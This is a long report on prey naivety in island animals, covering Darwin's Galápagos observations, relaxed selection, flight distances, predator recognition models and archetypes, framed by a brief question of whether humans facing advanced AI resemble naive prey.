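# Prey naivety on islands, and whether it is a fair analogy for humans facing AI

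## Prey naivety, and the question it raises about AI

Prey naivety is the failure of prey to recognise a predator, or to respond to it effectively, because they lack experience with that kind of predator. The best-known early description comes from the Galápagos, roughly 1,000 km off Ecuador, where Charles Darwin landed in September 1835. He wrote in his diary that the birds were "Strangers to Man" and thought humans "as innocent as their countrymen the huge Tortoises". Small birds hopped in the bushes three or four feet away and were not frightened when the men threw stones at them. A shipmate killed one with his hat, and Darwin pushed a large hawk off its branch with the end of his gun.

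Darwin returned to the subject in *Galapagos Archipelago*, a chapter in his published account of the voyage. On Charles Island, which settlers had occupied for about six years, he saw a boy sitting by a well with a switch, hitting the doves and finches as they came to drink. The boy had a small heap of them for his dinner and said he did this all the time. Darwin was surprised that it still worked, because buccaneers and whalers had been calling at the islands for 150 years, and their crews knocked down small birds for fun. The killing had made the birds somewhat warier. In 1684 a visitor named Cowley found turtledoves so tame that they settled on the men's hats and arms, until some of the company fired at them and they grew shyer. By 1835 the doves no longer landed on people, though they still came close enough to be killed with a stick.

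Darwin concluded that a bird's fear of man is "a particular instinct directed against him", separate from its general caution, and that a population acquires it over generations and passes it on. He rejected the explanation that Galápagos birds were tame because they had no enemies, since birds on the Falkland Islands were also tame and lived among foxes, hawks and owls. The upland geese there nested on islets to avoid the foxes, yet a man with a gun could shoot more of them in a day than he could carry. In Tierra del Fuego, where people had hunted the same species for ages, it was nearly as hard to kill as a wild goose in England. Darwin also pointed out that people harm few young birds in England in any given year, yet almost all of them are afraid of people. He recorded one exception in Arctic North America, where small birds were afraid of people although reportedly nobody had ever persecuted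 them.

Darwin inferred from the tame birds "what havoc the introduction of any new beast of prey must cause" before the local animals' instincts have adapted to "the stranger's craft or power". His inference already contained most of the later idea of prey naivety.

### What the terms cover

An introduced predator is one that people have brought, on purpose or by accident, to a place it had not reached by itself. Colonists released mongooses on many tropical islands to control rats. The rats had mostly arrived as stowaways, as did the snake that later wiped out most of Guam's forest birds. An incumbent is the species or population already established when a newcomer arrives. Ecologists more often write "native", but a population is an incumbent only in relation to a particular newcomer, so the same animals can be newcomers in one encounter and incumbents in the next.

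Naivety includes more than tameness. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* (Gérard, Jourdan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a lack of both recognition and effective defence, which it attributes to the lack of a shared evolutionary history with the predator. An animal that notices the danger but responds in the wrong way is therefore also naive, and ecologists grade such failures into levels. But island prey are also easy to kill for many reasons other than naivety. A flightless bird, for example, would be vulnerable to a cat even if it recognised the danger. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015) lists flightlessness, strong scent, noisy young and poor camouflage as further traits of prey that evolved without predators.

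### Evolved and individual naivety

An animal may lack experience of a predator because its ancestors never lived with one, or because it has never met one itself. Moseby and colleagues call the first condition evolutionary naivety and the second ontogenetic naivety; this report calls them evolved and individual naivety. Evolved naivety is shared by a population, in which natural selection did not favour fear of this kind of predator because there were no such predators to kill the less fearful animals. Individual naivety occurs in a single animal, often a captive-bred one, whose species may have lived beside the predator for a very long time.

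Crayfish show the individual kind of naivety. Louisiana farmers who raise red swamp crayfish drain their ponds and filter the water to keep fish out, so farmed crayfish grow up without meeting the largemouth bass, a native predator that wild crayfish know well. Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, poured water from a bass's tank into aquaria holding either wild or farmed crayfish. The wild crayfish spent about 80% of the ten-minute trial hiding in a piece of pipe, while the farmed ones hid no more than they did in clean water. Martin then tethered 25 of each along the shores of five lakes, on a metre of fishing line. A day later, about 45% of the wild crayfish and about 15% of the farmed ones had survived. Inexperience may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in diet and health. Part of the gap could also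 be inherited, since nobody knew how many generations the farmed stock had spent on farms.

To show that a difference between two populations is inherited, a researcher has to raise both in the same conditions and see whether it persists. Stratton, Nolte and Payseur (2023), in *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island*, did this with house mice from a remote island in the South Atlantic. The mice probably arrived on sailing ships from western Europe, a few hundred to a few thousand mouse generations ago, and have lived there without predators since. The laboratory had bred its island line in Wisconsin for more than 20 generations, alongside a line from the American mainland. The island mice still spent more time in the exposed middle of an open arena and ventured more often into the lit half of a two-chambered box. When the researchers crossed the lines and tested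 613 of the grandchildren, they found 41 stretches of the genome that influenced boldness and exploration. Boldness in an empty arena is not the same as failing to recognise a cat, but the result shows that a population can lose caution through genetic change and not only through upbringing. The mice, which would be the resident prey if a cat reached Gough, are themselves introduced predators that eat an estimated two million seabird eggs and chicks a year.

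The distinction matters because individual naivety can be short-lived. In *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022) describe moose in parts of North America that had lost their wolves and brown bears decades earlier. These moose responded less to the predators' sounds and scents, and at first more of them died when the predators returned. But moose have a long history with wolves, and they soon became warier. It is harder to know whether a population with no such history can catch up as fast. An animal can also have both kinds of naivety, as with an island marsupial bred behind a fence for release among foxes.

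### Why islands showed it first

Oceanic islands have never been joined to a continent, so their animals descend from ancestors that flew, swam or drifted there. Birds, bats, insects and lizards make the crossing, but land mammals seldom do, and many remote islands have no native land snakes either. Birds then evolve there for a very long time with no cats, rats, weasels or snakes near their nests.

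The original fauna of the Hawaiian Islands included flightless ibises, large flightless waterfowl and at least a dozen species of flightless rail, according to *Naïve Birds and Noble Savages* (Milberg and Tyrberg, 1993), a review of the birds that prehistoric people wiped out. Cuba, which unlike Hawaii had large mammals, had no big flightless plant-eating birds, although it had a flightless crane and a flightless rail.

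Prey naivety depends more on which kinds of predator are missing than on being on an island. According to *Reducing the rat threat to island birds*, birds that have already evolved aggressive defences against native rats or similar predators seem better able to protect their nests from introduced rats. In *Why Do Introduced Species Appear to Devastate Islands More Than Mainland Areas?*, Simberloff (1995) doubts that islands are fragile merely because they hold few species, and notes that invaders have done virtually every kind of island damage on mainlands too. He gives more weight to the absence of entire groups, especially land mammals.

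Island species are also more vulnerable to losses than continental ones. Their populations are small because there is little habitat. As Vitousek (1988) points out in *Diversity and Biological Invasions of Oceanic Islands*, most species on isolated islands are endemic, meaning that they live nowhere else, so a species that dies out on its island is usually extinct. Many island animals also breed slowly. If each pair raises one surviving chick every second year, a population can replace at most a quarter of its adults annually, and a predator that takes more than that every year will eventually wipe it out. In New Zealand, a single feral dog killed about 500 brown kiwis in six weeks, a case that Milberg and Tyrberg cite as an example of what one newcomer can do to a naive population.

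Of the roughly 108 bird species thought in the early 1990s to have become extinct since 1600, 90% had lived only on islands. That figure is often quoted alongside the word "naive", including by Milberg and Tyrberg, but it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to naivety rather than to small ranges, slow breeding, hunting and cleared forest. The timing of the losses is more informative. On islands that no one reached in prehistory, such as the Galápagos and Lord Howe, studies of old bones had found no vertebrate extinction in the last ten thousand years or so that definitely came before people. This suggests that island species survived until people arrived, but it doesn't show which of the changes people brought killed them.

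### From Darwin to Diamond and Case

Darwin was not sure that the "havoc" he described meant extinction. In a private note of June 1840, he supposed that a newly introduced beast of prey "would probably not exterminate a species well adapted to that country", though it would make the species much rarer. He thought the survivors might even be well placed to give rise to new species, for instance on higher ground.

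For the next century the evidence consisted mainly of travellers' stories. A visitor to Howland Island, in the central Pacific, reported in 1854 that he had to scuffle through the birds as one walks through dead leaves. Biologists who worked on islands, including David Lack in 1947 and Eberhard Curio in 1966, noted how close the animals let them come. Few people measured anything, as Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2010) complain in *Island Tameness*, a review of reduced wariness in island animals. At first, the observations about tameness also had little to do with the growing list of extinctions. By the 1950s the ornithologist James Greenway saw that many Pacific land birds must have vanished after Polynesian voyagers spread a small rat from island to island, but he was not yet making a claim about the birds' minds.

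In a 1986 overview of species introductions and extinctions, the ecologists Jared Diamond and Ted Case suggested that invading predators do so much damage on islands because the species there are naive. Gérard and colleagues credit them as among the first to suggest this. On this view, the extinctions and the doves at the well have the same cause. The idea can be tested, because it predicts that a given predator will do more harm to prey that have no experience of its kind than to prey that do.

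Case soon looked for that difference. People had put mongooses on some Pacific islands and not on others, so the introductions resembled a badly controlled experiment. Between 1984 and 1988 he walked transects of about a kilometre on both sorts of island, counting the lizards active by day. Case and Bolger (1991), in *The role of introduced species in shaping the distribution and abundance*, report nearly a hundred times as many lizards where there were no mongooses. That is an enormous effect of predation, but it is weaker evidence for naivety than it looks, because the counts combined native and introduced lizards, and on the Hawaiian islands in the survey every reptile species was introduced. For the claim that "predator-naive" natives suffer more, Case and Bolger relied on the record of extinctions and on species lists from 17 islands. For their size, mongoose islands had slightly more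 introduced species than mongoose-free ones, but they also had somewhat more native species, which is not what the claim predicts. Neither difference was statistically significant, and nearly half of the islands had no native reptiles left to compare.

Ecologists have since invoked naivety far more often than they have tested it. Gérard and colleagues observe that tests on islands took place hundreds or thousands of years after the predators arrived, when the prey had had time to change. Wallach and colleagues, among the hypothesis's sharpest critics, accept that animals are often naive when they first meet an unfamiliar predator and that isolated islands offer the clearest examples, but they dispute that the naivety lasts.

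### The question about AI

Humans evolved to deal with large carnivores and with one another, but not with machines that might come to out-think them, just as Galápagos doves had not evolved to deal with humans. Some people who fear advanced AI argue that it could do to humans what humans have done to other species. Island prey raise a narrower question. If species with no evolved response to a new kind of threat tend to fare badly, is that a reason to expect humans to fare badly with AI? The analogy could fail if naivety turns out to explain little of what the islands lost. Even if naivety explains much of that loss, the analogy could fail because humans have ways of meeting an unfamiliar danger that doves do not.

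## How island animals lose their defences

The first animals to reach a predator-free island bring the defences that helped their ancestors survive among predators on the mainland. Their descendants become naive, and biologists mostly explain the change by the time and energy that the defences take.

Caution takes up an animal's time and attention whether or not a predator is near. *What Need for Speed?* (Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of running in Greek lizards, points out that a lizard that runs into a crevice stops feeding and basking. A wallaby that keeps lifting its head to look around eats less. *Moving to suburbia* (Blumstein, 2002) adds that an animal watching for predators has less attention to spare for choosing a mate. Where predators are common, careless animals die young, so caution is worth these losses. On an island without predators, careless animals survive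 too, and with more time to feed they tend to leave more young. Biologists call it relaxed selection when natural selection on a trait weakens because the danger it guarded against has gone. The trait still has its drawbacks, so selection may now work against it, and the defence decays over the generations.

How fast island animals lose a defence depends largely on how much it reduces their number of surviving young. In the simplest case, young animals are either wary or careless like their parents, and wary animals leave a fraction *s* fewer surviving young. The ratio of careless to wary animals then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) each generation. If 5% of the colonists are careless, that ratio has to rise 361-fold, from 1:19 to 19:1, before 95% of the population is careless. This takes about 590 generations if *s* is 1%, and about 56 if *s* is 10%. Real wariness depends on many genes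 and on experience, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a defence that greatly reduces the number of surviving young should disappear long before one that reduces it only slightly.

Animals can also lose a defence that does not reduce their survival or reproduction. Without predators, mutations that damage it no longer get their carriers killed, and some spread by chance, a process called genetic drift. In their 2010 review, Cooper and Pérez-Mellado describe how selection removes defences that have become a burden, while drift removes those that have not. Semegen and colleagues expect drift to take far longer. They also warn that small, long-isolated populations become inbred, which can make animals run more slowly for reasons unrelated to predators.

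Island animals that lack a defence have not always lost it. *From tameness to wariness* reports an experiment on the Mediterranean island of Menorca and its islets, in which native wall lizards ignored the scent of snakes. The paper leaves open whether their ancestors could ever recognise that scent.

### Measuring island tameness

Island tameness is the reduced wariness of animals that have long lived on islands with few or no predators. Biologists usually measure it by flight initiation distance, which is the distance between an animal and an approaching threat when the animal starts to flee. They normally act as the threat themselves, walking towards the animal at a steady pace.

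The broadest comparison is *Island tameness: living on islands reduces flight initiation distance* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014), which uses published measurements for 66 lizard species from five continents and from islands in the Atlantic, Pacific, Caribbean and Mediterranean. About 25 of the species lived on islands. The researchers included only approaches at a slow walk and left out populations that were used to people. They also adjusted for body length and walking speed, because large lizards flee sooner than small ones and all lizards flee sooner from someone walking fast.

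Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, especially on islands farther from the mainland. Distance from the mainland, body length and walking speed together explained 43% of the variation in how close people could get among all the species, and 65% among the island species. The published test statistics imply that distance from the mainland accounts for roughly 23% of the variation that the other two factors leave unexplained, or about 46% on islands alone. That is a strong effect for a comparison across so many kinds of lizard, although the 46% figure is based on only two dozen species.

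Cooper, Pyron and Garland also checked whether the island species simply belonged to tame families. Models that left out the lizards' family tree fitted the data better than models that included it. Close relatives were therefore not especially alike in how soon they fled, which suggests that this behaviour can change quickly when a population's circumstances change.

This evidence is weak because nobody had counted the predators. Researchers used distance from the mainland as a proxy for safety, on the reasonable assumption that predatory mammals seldom reach remote islands. But remote islands may differ in other ways. If food is scarce there, for example, an animal loses more by abandoning a meal to flee. Comparisons between neighbouring islets with known predators test the effect of predation more directly, but their results are mixed. In the Balearic Islands, Cooper and Pérez-Mellado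 (2012) found that flight initiation distance rose with predation pressure. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of behaviour on islands by Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022), lists this result for the Ibiza wall lizard only and reports no such relationship in its sister species across nine islets.

Some island animals are not tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that when researchers chased lizards in the Gulf of California, 58% escaped on seven islands, against 14% on the neighbouring peninsula. This may be because people had been collecting the island lizards. In Japan, according to Gavriilidi and colleagues, bull-headed shrikes flee sooner on islands, where rats may put them at greater risk. These exceptions fit relaxed selection fairly well, since it predicts tameness where danger is low, and some islands are dangerous.

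### Bodies change too

Running speed declines along with wariness. Semegen and colleagues caught 526 Aegean wall lizards at 22 sites in Greece, all but one of them on islands, and ran each lizard three times along a track. Lizards from islands with cats or stone martens ran on average 32% faster than lizards from islands with no predators, though only three islands had no predators.

Flightlessness is the most extreme loss of defence. Flight lets a bird escape, find food and move to new places, but it requires large muscles that take a lot of energy to maintain. On an island without mammals, a bird that feeds on the ground may gain little from flying. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* (van de Crommenacker, Bunbury and colleagues, 2019) reports that birds from 26 families have lost the ability to fly. The rails, a family of mostly ground-living birds, have lost it most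 often, and more than a quarter of the living species cannot fly. New Zealand alone had 15 flightless species with close relatives elsewhere that fly.

The white-throated rail is unusual because the same species includes birds that fly and birds that do not. The rails on Madagascar fly. Those on Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles, cannot. A third population, on nearby Assumption Island, flew poorly and was extinct by 1937. Van de Crommenacker and colleagues measured museum skins of all three and found the wings shortest on Aldabra:

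| Population | Flight | Average wing length, males | Average tail length, males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Flies | 154 mm | 62 mm |
| Assumption | Flew poorly | 135 mm | 54 mm |
| Aldabra | Flightless | 117 mm | 33 mm |

To date the change, the team compared short stretches of DNA from 38 birds. They estimated that the island rails separated from those on Madagascar between about 70,000 and 130,000 years ago, so the Aldabra birds must have lost flight within that time. The upper limit is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers set their molecular clock by the date when the sea last exposed the atoll, about 125,000 years ago. A fossil leg bone from an Aldabra rail gives some separate support for a rapid change. It is about 100,000 years old and falls within the size range of today's flightless birds, and other researchers have argued from it that the population was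 already flightless. If they are right, the loss took perhaps 25,000 years, though the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate.

Van de Crommenacker and colleagues think selection drove the change, since the birds changed so much with so little genetic divergence. Smaller flight muscles save energy, which the birds may have needed to get through Aldabra's long dry season. They are the last of the 12 to 17 flightless bird lineages that lived in the western Indian Ocean before people came.

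### How quickly behaviour can change

Behaviour can change much faster than wings. In 2003 the government of Australia's Northern Territory moved 45 northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to Astell Island off the north coast. According to *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them* (Science News), the move was meant to protect them from cane toads, which are poisonous and had killed many quolls on the mainland. The island also had no cats or dingoes. Jolly, Webb and Phillips later tested how island and mainland quolls reacted to the smell of cats and dingoes (*The perils of paradise*, 2018). The mainland quolls avoided it, but the island quolls, after 13 generations of about a year each, showed no sign of recognising it.

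The experiment also included young quolls born in captivity. Those with mainland parents avoided the smells even though they had never met a cat or a dingo, so mainland quolls do not seem to learn this from experience. The island population had therefore probably lost an inherited aversion, unless the captive mothers passed on their caution in some other way.

Thirteen generations is a very short time for selection to remove an inherited defence. In the simple model above, a shift from 5% careless animals to 95% in 13 generations would require wary quolls to leave about 36% fewer young. Even if half of the founders had been careless, wary quolls would have to leave about 20% fewer. Avoiding the smell of an absent predator seems unlikely to reduce breeding that much. Chance may explain part of the change, since 45 founders carry only a sample of the mainland's genes, and perhaps only some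 of them bred.

Other populations have changed over similarly short periods. Cooper, Pyron and Garland cite lizards whose flight initiation distance shortened within 30 years of their introduction to an island with fewer predators. Wallach and colleagues mention brushtail possums that spent more time on the ground after 15 years without introduced mammalian predators. They also cite an estimate that animals living close to people, where some predators are scarcer, reduce their defences within 20 generations on average. Most such cases do not show whether the animals inherited their tameness or merely lacked practice. Gavriilidi and colleagues' review includes a study of tiger snakes in which adults from places with many predators defended themselves more vigorously when handled, but newborns from those places did not, so the difference developed as the snakes grew up.

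The clearest evidence of inherited change is still that Gough Island mice remained bold in the laboratory. Their boldness involves many regions of the genome, rather than the loss of a single "fear gene". Most of the regions that Stratton and colleagues identified had modest effects, typically less than 0.4 standard deviations, and many affected only one behaviour or affected it at only one age. In some regions, the island variant shifted behaviour in the opposite direction from the overall difference between the island and mainland lines. Selection for boldness would not have favoured those variants, so they may have become established by chance, on the island or during inbreeding in the laboratory.

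### Why a defence can outlast the predator

The tammar wallabies of Kangaroo Island, which are about the size of a cat, seem at first to have kept their defences. Rising seas cut the island off from South Australia about 9,500 years ago, and its wallabies have lived almost without mammalian predators since. To find out what they still recognised, Blumstein and colleagues trained captive wallabies to feed between two windows, then wheeled stuffed or model animals into view on a cart. The empty cart and a stuffed wallaby served as controls. When a fox or a cat appeared, the Kangaroo Island wallabies ate less, looked around more and thumped their feet in alarm, though they had presumably never seen either animal in the wild.

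Wallabies in New Zealand seemed to lose more of their defences in about 130 years than those on Kangaroo Island did in 9,500. *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis* (Blumstein, Daniel and Springett, 2004) describes a similar test on wallabies from New Zealand's Kawau Island. Their ancestors had lived among dingoes and other predators on the Australian mainland until settlers shipped them to New Zealand about 130 years before the study. The Kawau wallabies reacted to a model of a thylacine, the extinct marsupial "tiger", but they seemed to be responding to little more than its size, because it was the largest object they were shown.

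The proposed explanation is the multipredator hypothesis. Most prey have several predators, and defences against one often work against the others, so these defences evolve as a connected set. An animal that watches for eagles is also more likely to notice a fox. Blumstein and colleagues (2009) argue that losing one predator should have little effect while others remain, because the remaining predators keep the whole set useful. Selection relaxes on the whole set only when every predator has gone. Kangaroo Island still had wedge-tailed eagles, which can kill a wallaby, whereas the New Zealand wallabies had no significant predators.

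Another test is whether animals spend less time on watch when they feed in a larger group. Many do, because each one runs less risk and shares the watching. Researchers filmed wallabies at four sites and counted the companions within ten metres of each. The wallabies showed this group effect at the three sites with some kind of predator, but not at the predator-free site in New Zealand. However, low numbers might explain the New Zealand result, since people had been shooting and poisoning the wallabies there. Western grey kangaroos offer a neater comparison, because they share Kangaroo Island with the wallabies but the adults are too big to have much to fear from eagles. Blumstein reports that the island's kangaroos had lost the group effect that mainland kangaroos still showed.

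Birds fit the hypothesis too. On Santa Rosa Island, off California, a jay that robs nests died out at least a century ago, but ravens, which also rob nests, are still familiar there. *An island bird community retains anti-predator behavior* reports that the island's birds responded to a jay much as they did to a raven, and much as birds did on neighbouring Santa Cruz, where the jay survives. The Greek lizards only partly support the hypothesis. Populations living with snakes, rats or birds of prey, but without cats or martens, ran at intermediate speeds. However, the presence of hunting mammals predicted speed best and the number of predator types predicted it poorly, so one predator cannot always make up for the absence of another.

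The evidence is still limited, because the wallaby work compares only a few populations and includes just one history of complete isolation. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, a study of island pitvipers, also discusses a simpler explanation than the multipredator hypothesis, which is that a defence against a once-deadly predator may persist merely because it does the animal little harm. Californian ground squirrels still respond correctly to rattlesnakes in places that have had none for more than 70,000 years, and Blumstein cites an estimate of up to 300,000. Those squirrels presumably had other predators throughout, so both explanations fit.

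### Which defences go first

Learned defences disappear fastest, because a single generation without predators is enough to lose them. Because they are learned, they can also return once the predators do. Blumstein puts recognition of smells and sounds in this group. When wallabies and their smaller relatives, the pademelons, could choose between a feeder with predator dung or urine beneath it and one with the dung or urine of a plant-eater, animals without experience of predators did not avoid the predator's smell. The wallabies also did not react to recordings of dingoes or eagles. Blumstein suggests that an inborn aversion to the smell would be a disadvantage, since the animal would keep avoiding good feeding places where no predator lived. The captive-born quolls are evidence against extending this to all marsupials, as they avoided the smell of cats and dingoes without experience of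 either.

Animals should first lose the inherited defences that take the most time and energy, such as fleeing early from everything that moves. Responses that an animal seldom has to use take little of either and can last for thousands of years, especially where some other predator keeps them useful. Recognising a predator by sight appears to be one of these. A population can therefore lose some defences and keep others. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado note that island wallabies, including those on Kangaroo Island, let a person come about three times as close as mainland wallabies do before they flee. Yet Kangaroo Island wallabies still stopped eating when they saw a stuffed fox.

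## How prey recognise a predator, and how recognition fails

A wallaby that notices a fox, as those on Kangaroo Island did, can still be caught if it responds in the wrong way. In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman divided prey naivety into three levels, according to where the defence breaks down. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016) summarise the levels in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* At level one, prey do not recognise the danger and do nothing. At level two, they recognise it but respond in a way that does not suit how the predator hunts. At level three, they respond suitably, but the predator hunts too well for them to escape.

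Hard clams in New Jersey show level one naivety towards the Asian shore crab, first seen there a few decades ago. Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, kept clams in tubs of sediment for a week, some of them with a caged crab. The clams burrowed deepest near a native blue crab, but no deeper near an Asian shore crab than with no crab at all. In a second experiment, shore crabs ate twice as many clams at the depth clams chose without a blue crab nearby as at 2.3 cm, the depth they chose near one. The clams came from hatcheries and had probably never met a crab, so their fear of blue crabs is probably inherited.

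The New Zealand mudsnail, an introduced species in North America, shows level two naivety towards crayfish there. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010) write in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* that the snails detect the crayfish's scent and hide under rocks or burrow into the stream bed. This works against fish, but crayfish often live under rocks and eat many of the snails.

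Level three is harder to illustrate because it is often unclear whether a response was wrong or merely not good enough. European water voles are a borderline case. They have an inborn fear of the introduced American mink and run into their burrows, which is sensible when the predator is too big to follow, but female mink are small enough to get in. Sih and colleagues call this response inappropriate, which would make it level two, though the burrow does at least keep out larger mink.

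Some ecologists add over-reaction as a fourth level. Carthey and Blumstein, in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, give the example of an animal that hides from a new predator for too long and misses the chance to feed. The losses can be large even when the newcomer is harmless. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled prey that could not tell harmless strangers, such as tourists, from predators. When the strangers were present in 22.5% of situations, the prey's expected number of offspring fell by about 75%, and was still down by more than 60% after the prey had adjusted their behaviour as well as they could. The prey also died younger, although the strangers killed none of them and none starved. Hiding so often used up their energy reserves, which forced them to feed when real predators were about.

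Prey that ignore a new predator lose no feeding time, but they are easy to catch, and Sih and colleagues point out that these easy meals help the predator's population grow. Prey that respond wrongly may be worse off, since they lose feeding time and still get eaten.

### Recognition as a decision under uncertainty

An animal that hears a twig snap cannot be sure what broke it. If it runs from a falling branch, it loses time and energy. If it ignores a fox, it may die. Let C_f be the cost of a needless flight and C_m the cost of failing to flee from a real predator, both measured in expected future offspring. If the probability of a predator is *p*, staying put costs *p* × C_m on average and fleeing costs (1 − *p*) × C_f. The animal should therefore flee when

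*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

C_m is the value the animal gains by fleeing, not the whole value of its life, so it is small if the predator would catch the animal anyway.

If, for illustration, C_f is 1 and C_m is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that fled from every disturbance with a 1% chance of being a predator would flee needlessly 99 times out of 100, and it would still do very slightly better than one that stayed. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is far better than one that misses a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain and vomiting, which also tend to do little harm compared with the harm they prevent.

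The rarer predators are, the stronger the evidence an animal needs to justify flight. If predators cause 5% of the disturbances it notices, the risk is already well above the 1% threshold, so the animal should flee even when a cue is equally likely from a predator or a harmless source. It should stay put only if the cue is at least five times as likely from a harmless source as from a predator. If predators cause only 0.05% of disturbances, the cue has to be about 20 times as likely from a predator as from a harmless source to justify flight.

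This is a simple case of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to choose between two actions when the evidence is ambiguous. In the notation of Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, the weakest cue that justifies flight is the one for which

P(cue | predator) / P(cue | no predator) = [(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀] × (C_f / C_m)

if C_f and C_m replace the differences in payoff that they write out in full. Here *p*₀ is the probability of a predator before the animal has noticed the cue. With the illustrative costs above, the right-hand side is 0.19 when predators cause 5% of disturbances and about 20 when they cause 0.05%.

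Natural selection, and sometimes learning, determines how strong a cue must be before an animal flees, so the threshold suits past dangers. If predators cause one in a million disturbances on an island, fleeing from a cue is worthwhile only if a predator is about 10,000 times likelier to produce it than something harmless is. Few sights or sounds are that distinctive, so ignoring nearly everything is close to the best policy. If cats then arrive and soon cause 5% of disturbances, the best policy changes at once, but the island's birds keep behaving as if predators were almost unknown.

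The formula is limited because it treats each alarm as if it were the only one. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up ten units of energy before it can breed. It loses a unit in every period it spends hiding and gains one in every period it spends feeding. When danger rose from 5% of periods to 20%, the best strategy became bolder, whereas the simple formula predicts more caution. Hiding from a persistent danger only postpones the risk and leaves the animal hungrier. When the model included a constant risk of death from other causes, such as disease, the best strategy was most cautious at some intermediate level of danger. An animal that keeps feeding near a common predator may therefore have recognised it.

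### General and specific cues

Prey can fail to recognise a new predator even when they quickly flee familiar ones, because the new predator may not give off the cues they rely on. Sih and colleagues distinguish between specific cues, which come only from a particular predator, such as its scent, and general cues, which come from many sources, some of them harmless. Many aquatic animals respond to chemicals from injured members of their own species, and almost any predator that feeds messily will release these chemicals. Others respond to any large moving object. Rodents often judge danger by how much cover there is, which can be a better guide than the urine of a particular predator.

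Sih and colleagues argue that prey relying on general cues should cope better with new predators. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a disturbance is three times as likely to involve a large shape moving suddenly if a predator caused it, and 200 times as likely to carry the scent of the local snake. Where predators cause 5% of disturbances, the moving shape is enough to justify flight. Where they cause 0.05%, the shape falls short of the required factor of 20, and only the scent is enough. Cats move suddenly but do not smell of snake, so if they arrive in both places, only the prey in the first will run from them.

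Prey that rely on general cues flee needlessly more often, so the best choice of cue depends on whether needless flight or missing a predator does more harm. Sih and colleagues expect animals that can easily outrun their usual predators to use specific cues, because they can wait until the last second and still escape. Animals that struggle to escape should respond to more general cues. Prey should also use specific cues where food is scarce and grows only in the open, because each needless flight then does more harm. In the formula, raising C_f from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from about 1% to about 9%.

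Some prey respond only when they detect two cues at once, such as a predator's scent and the scent of injured prey. This reduces false alarms, but it also means they don't respond to a new predator until they detect both cues.

Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, turned this argument, originally made in words and diagrams, into a formal model and confirmed part of it. In the model, prey responded poorly to new predators that did not closely resemble familiar ones. A past with more predators, or more kinds of them, could reduce the impact of a new one, but under some conditions it increased it. Prey from places where danger had been easy to tell from safety could also be more vulnerable to new predators, even though they would have made few mistakes before the newcomer arrived.

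Sih and colleagues make a similar argument about how prey respond to predators. An escape specialised for one predator can expose an animal to another. Some mayflies escape stoneflies hunting along the stream bed by swimming up into open water, where fish are more likely to eat them. Moving less and staying under cover offers some protection from most predators, though it is not the best defence against any one of them.

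A newly arrived species can also be naive about local predators. When Asian shore crabs in New Jersey detected an adult blue crab, which eats them, they fed less but kept moving about, whereas young blue crabs and long-established European green crabs mostly stayed still. Papacostas and Freestone then tethered 11 crabs of the three species on open sediment for a day. Predators ate all of the shore crabs but only one of each of the other species. The sample is very small, but the result fits Sih and colleagues' suggestion that some introduced predators fail to establish themselves because they don't know the local dangers. Introduced predators may have less trouble finding food. In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) put out the scent of bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, where the local foxes had no experience of them. The foxes took more interest in it than in the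 scent of black rats, which they knew. A fox usually benefits from investigating a strange smell, because it loses very little by doing so and may find a meal.

### Predator archetypes

A predator archetype is a group of predators that look, smell and hunt enough alike for prey to treat them as one kind. A defence against one member of the group should also work against the others, including those the prey have never met. Carthey and Blumstein quote a stricter definition, under which an archetype is the set of predators against which a given set of defences works. This definition is nearly circular, because researchers could tell which predators belong to an archetype only by watching which ones the prey escape. In practice, ecologists often group predators by biological family instead, so wolves, dogs and foxes count as one archetype and cats as another.

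Carthey and Blumstein use archetypes as part of a broader scheme for predicting whether prey will recognise a predator. They first consider whether the prey have any history with that particular predator. If not, they consider whether the prey have lived with anything similar, and then whether the newcomer has features that mark predators in general. These might include sulphurous compounds from digested meat or, in some places, large forward-facing eyes. Some prey treat anything unfamiliar as a threat. The scheme covers 11 situations and predicts recognition in seven of them.

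| Predator and its history with the prey | Will prey recognise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Native, never left | Yes | Prey have adapted to it |
| Native, returned after an absence during which other predators remained | Yes | The other predators kept the defences useful |
| Native, returned after a short absence with no other predators | Yes | The defences have not yet decayed |
| Native, returned after a medium absence with no other predators | Yes, after some contact | Experience reactivates an unused ability |
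| Native, returned after a long absence with no other predators | No | Relaxed selection has removed the ability |
| New, similar to a familiar predator | Yes | Prey know the archetype |
| New, unlike familiar predators but with general marks of a predator | Yes | Prey respond to those marks |
| New, unlike familiar predators and without such marks | No | Nothing identifies it as dangerous |
| New, to prey that have no history with any predator | No | Prey have no relevant experience |
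| Introduced a short time ago | No | Prey have not had time to learn or adapt |
| Introduced long enough ago | Yes | Prey have learned or adapted |

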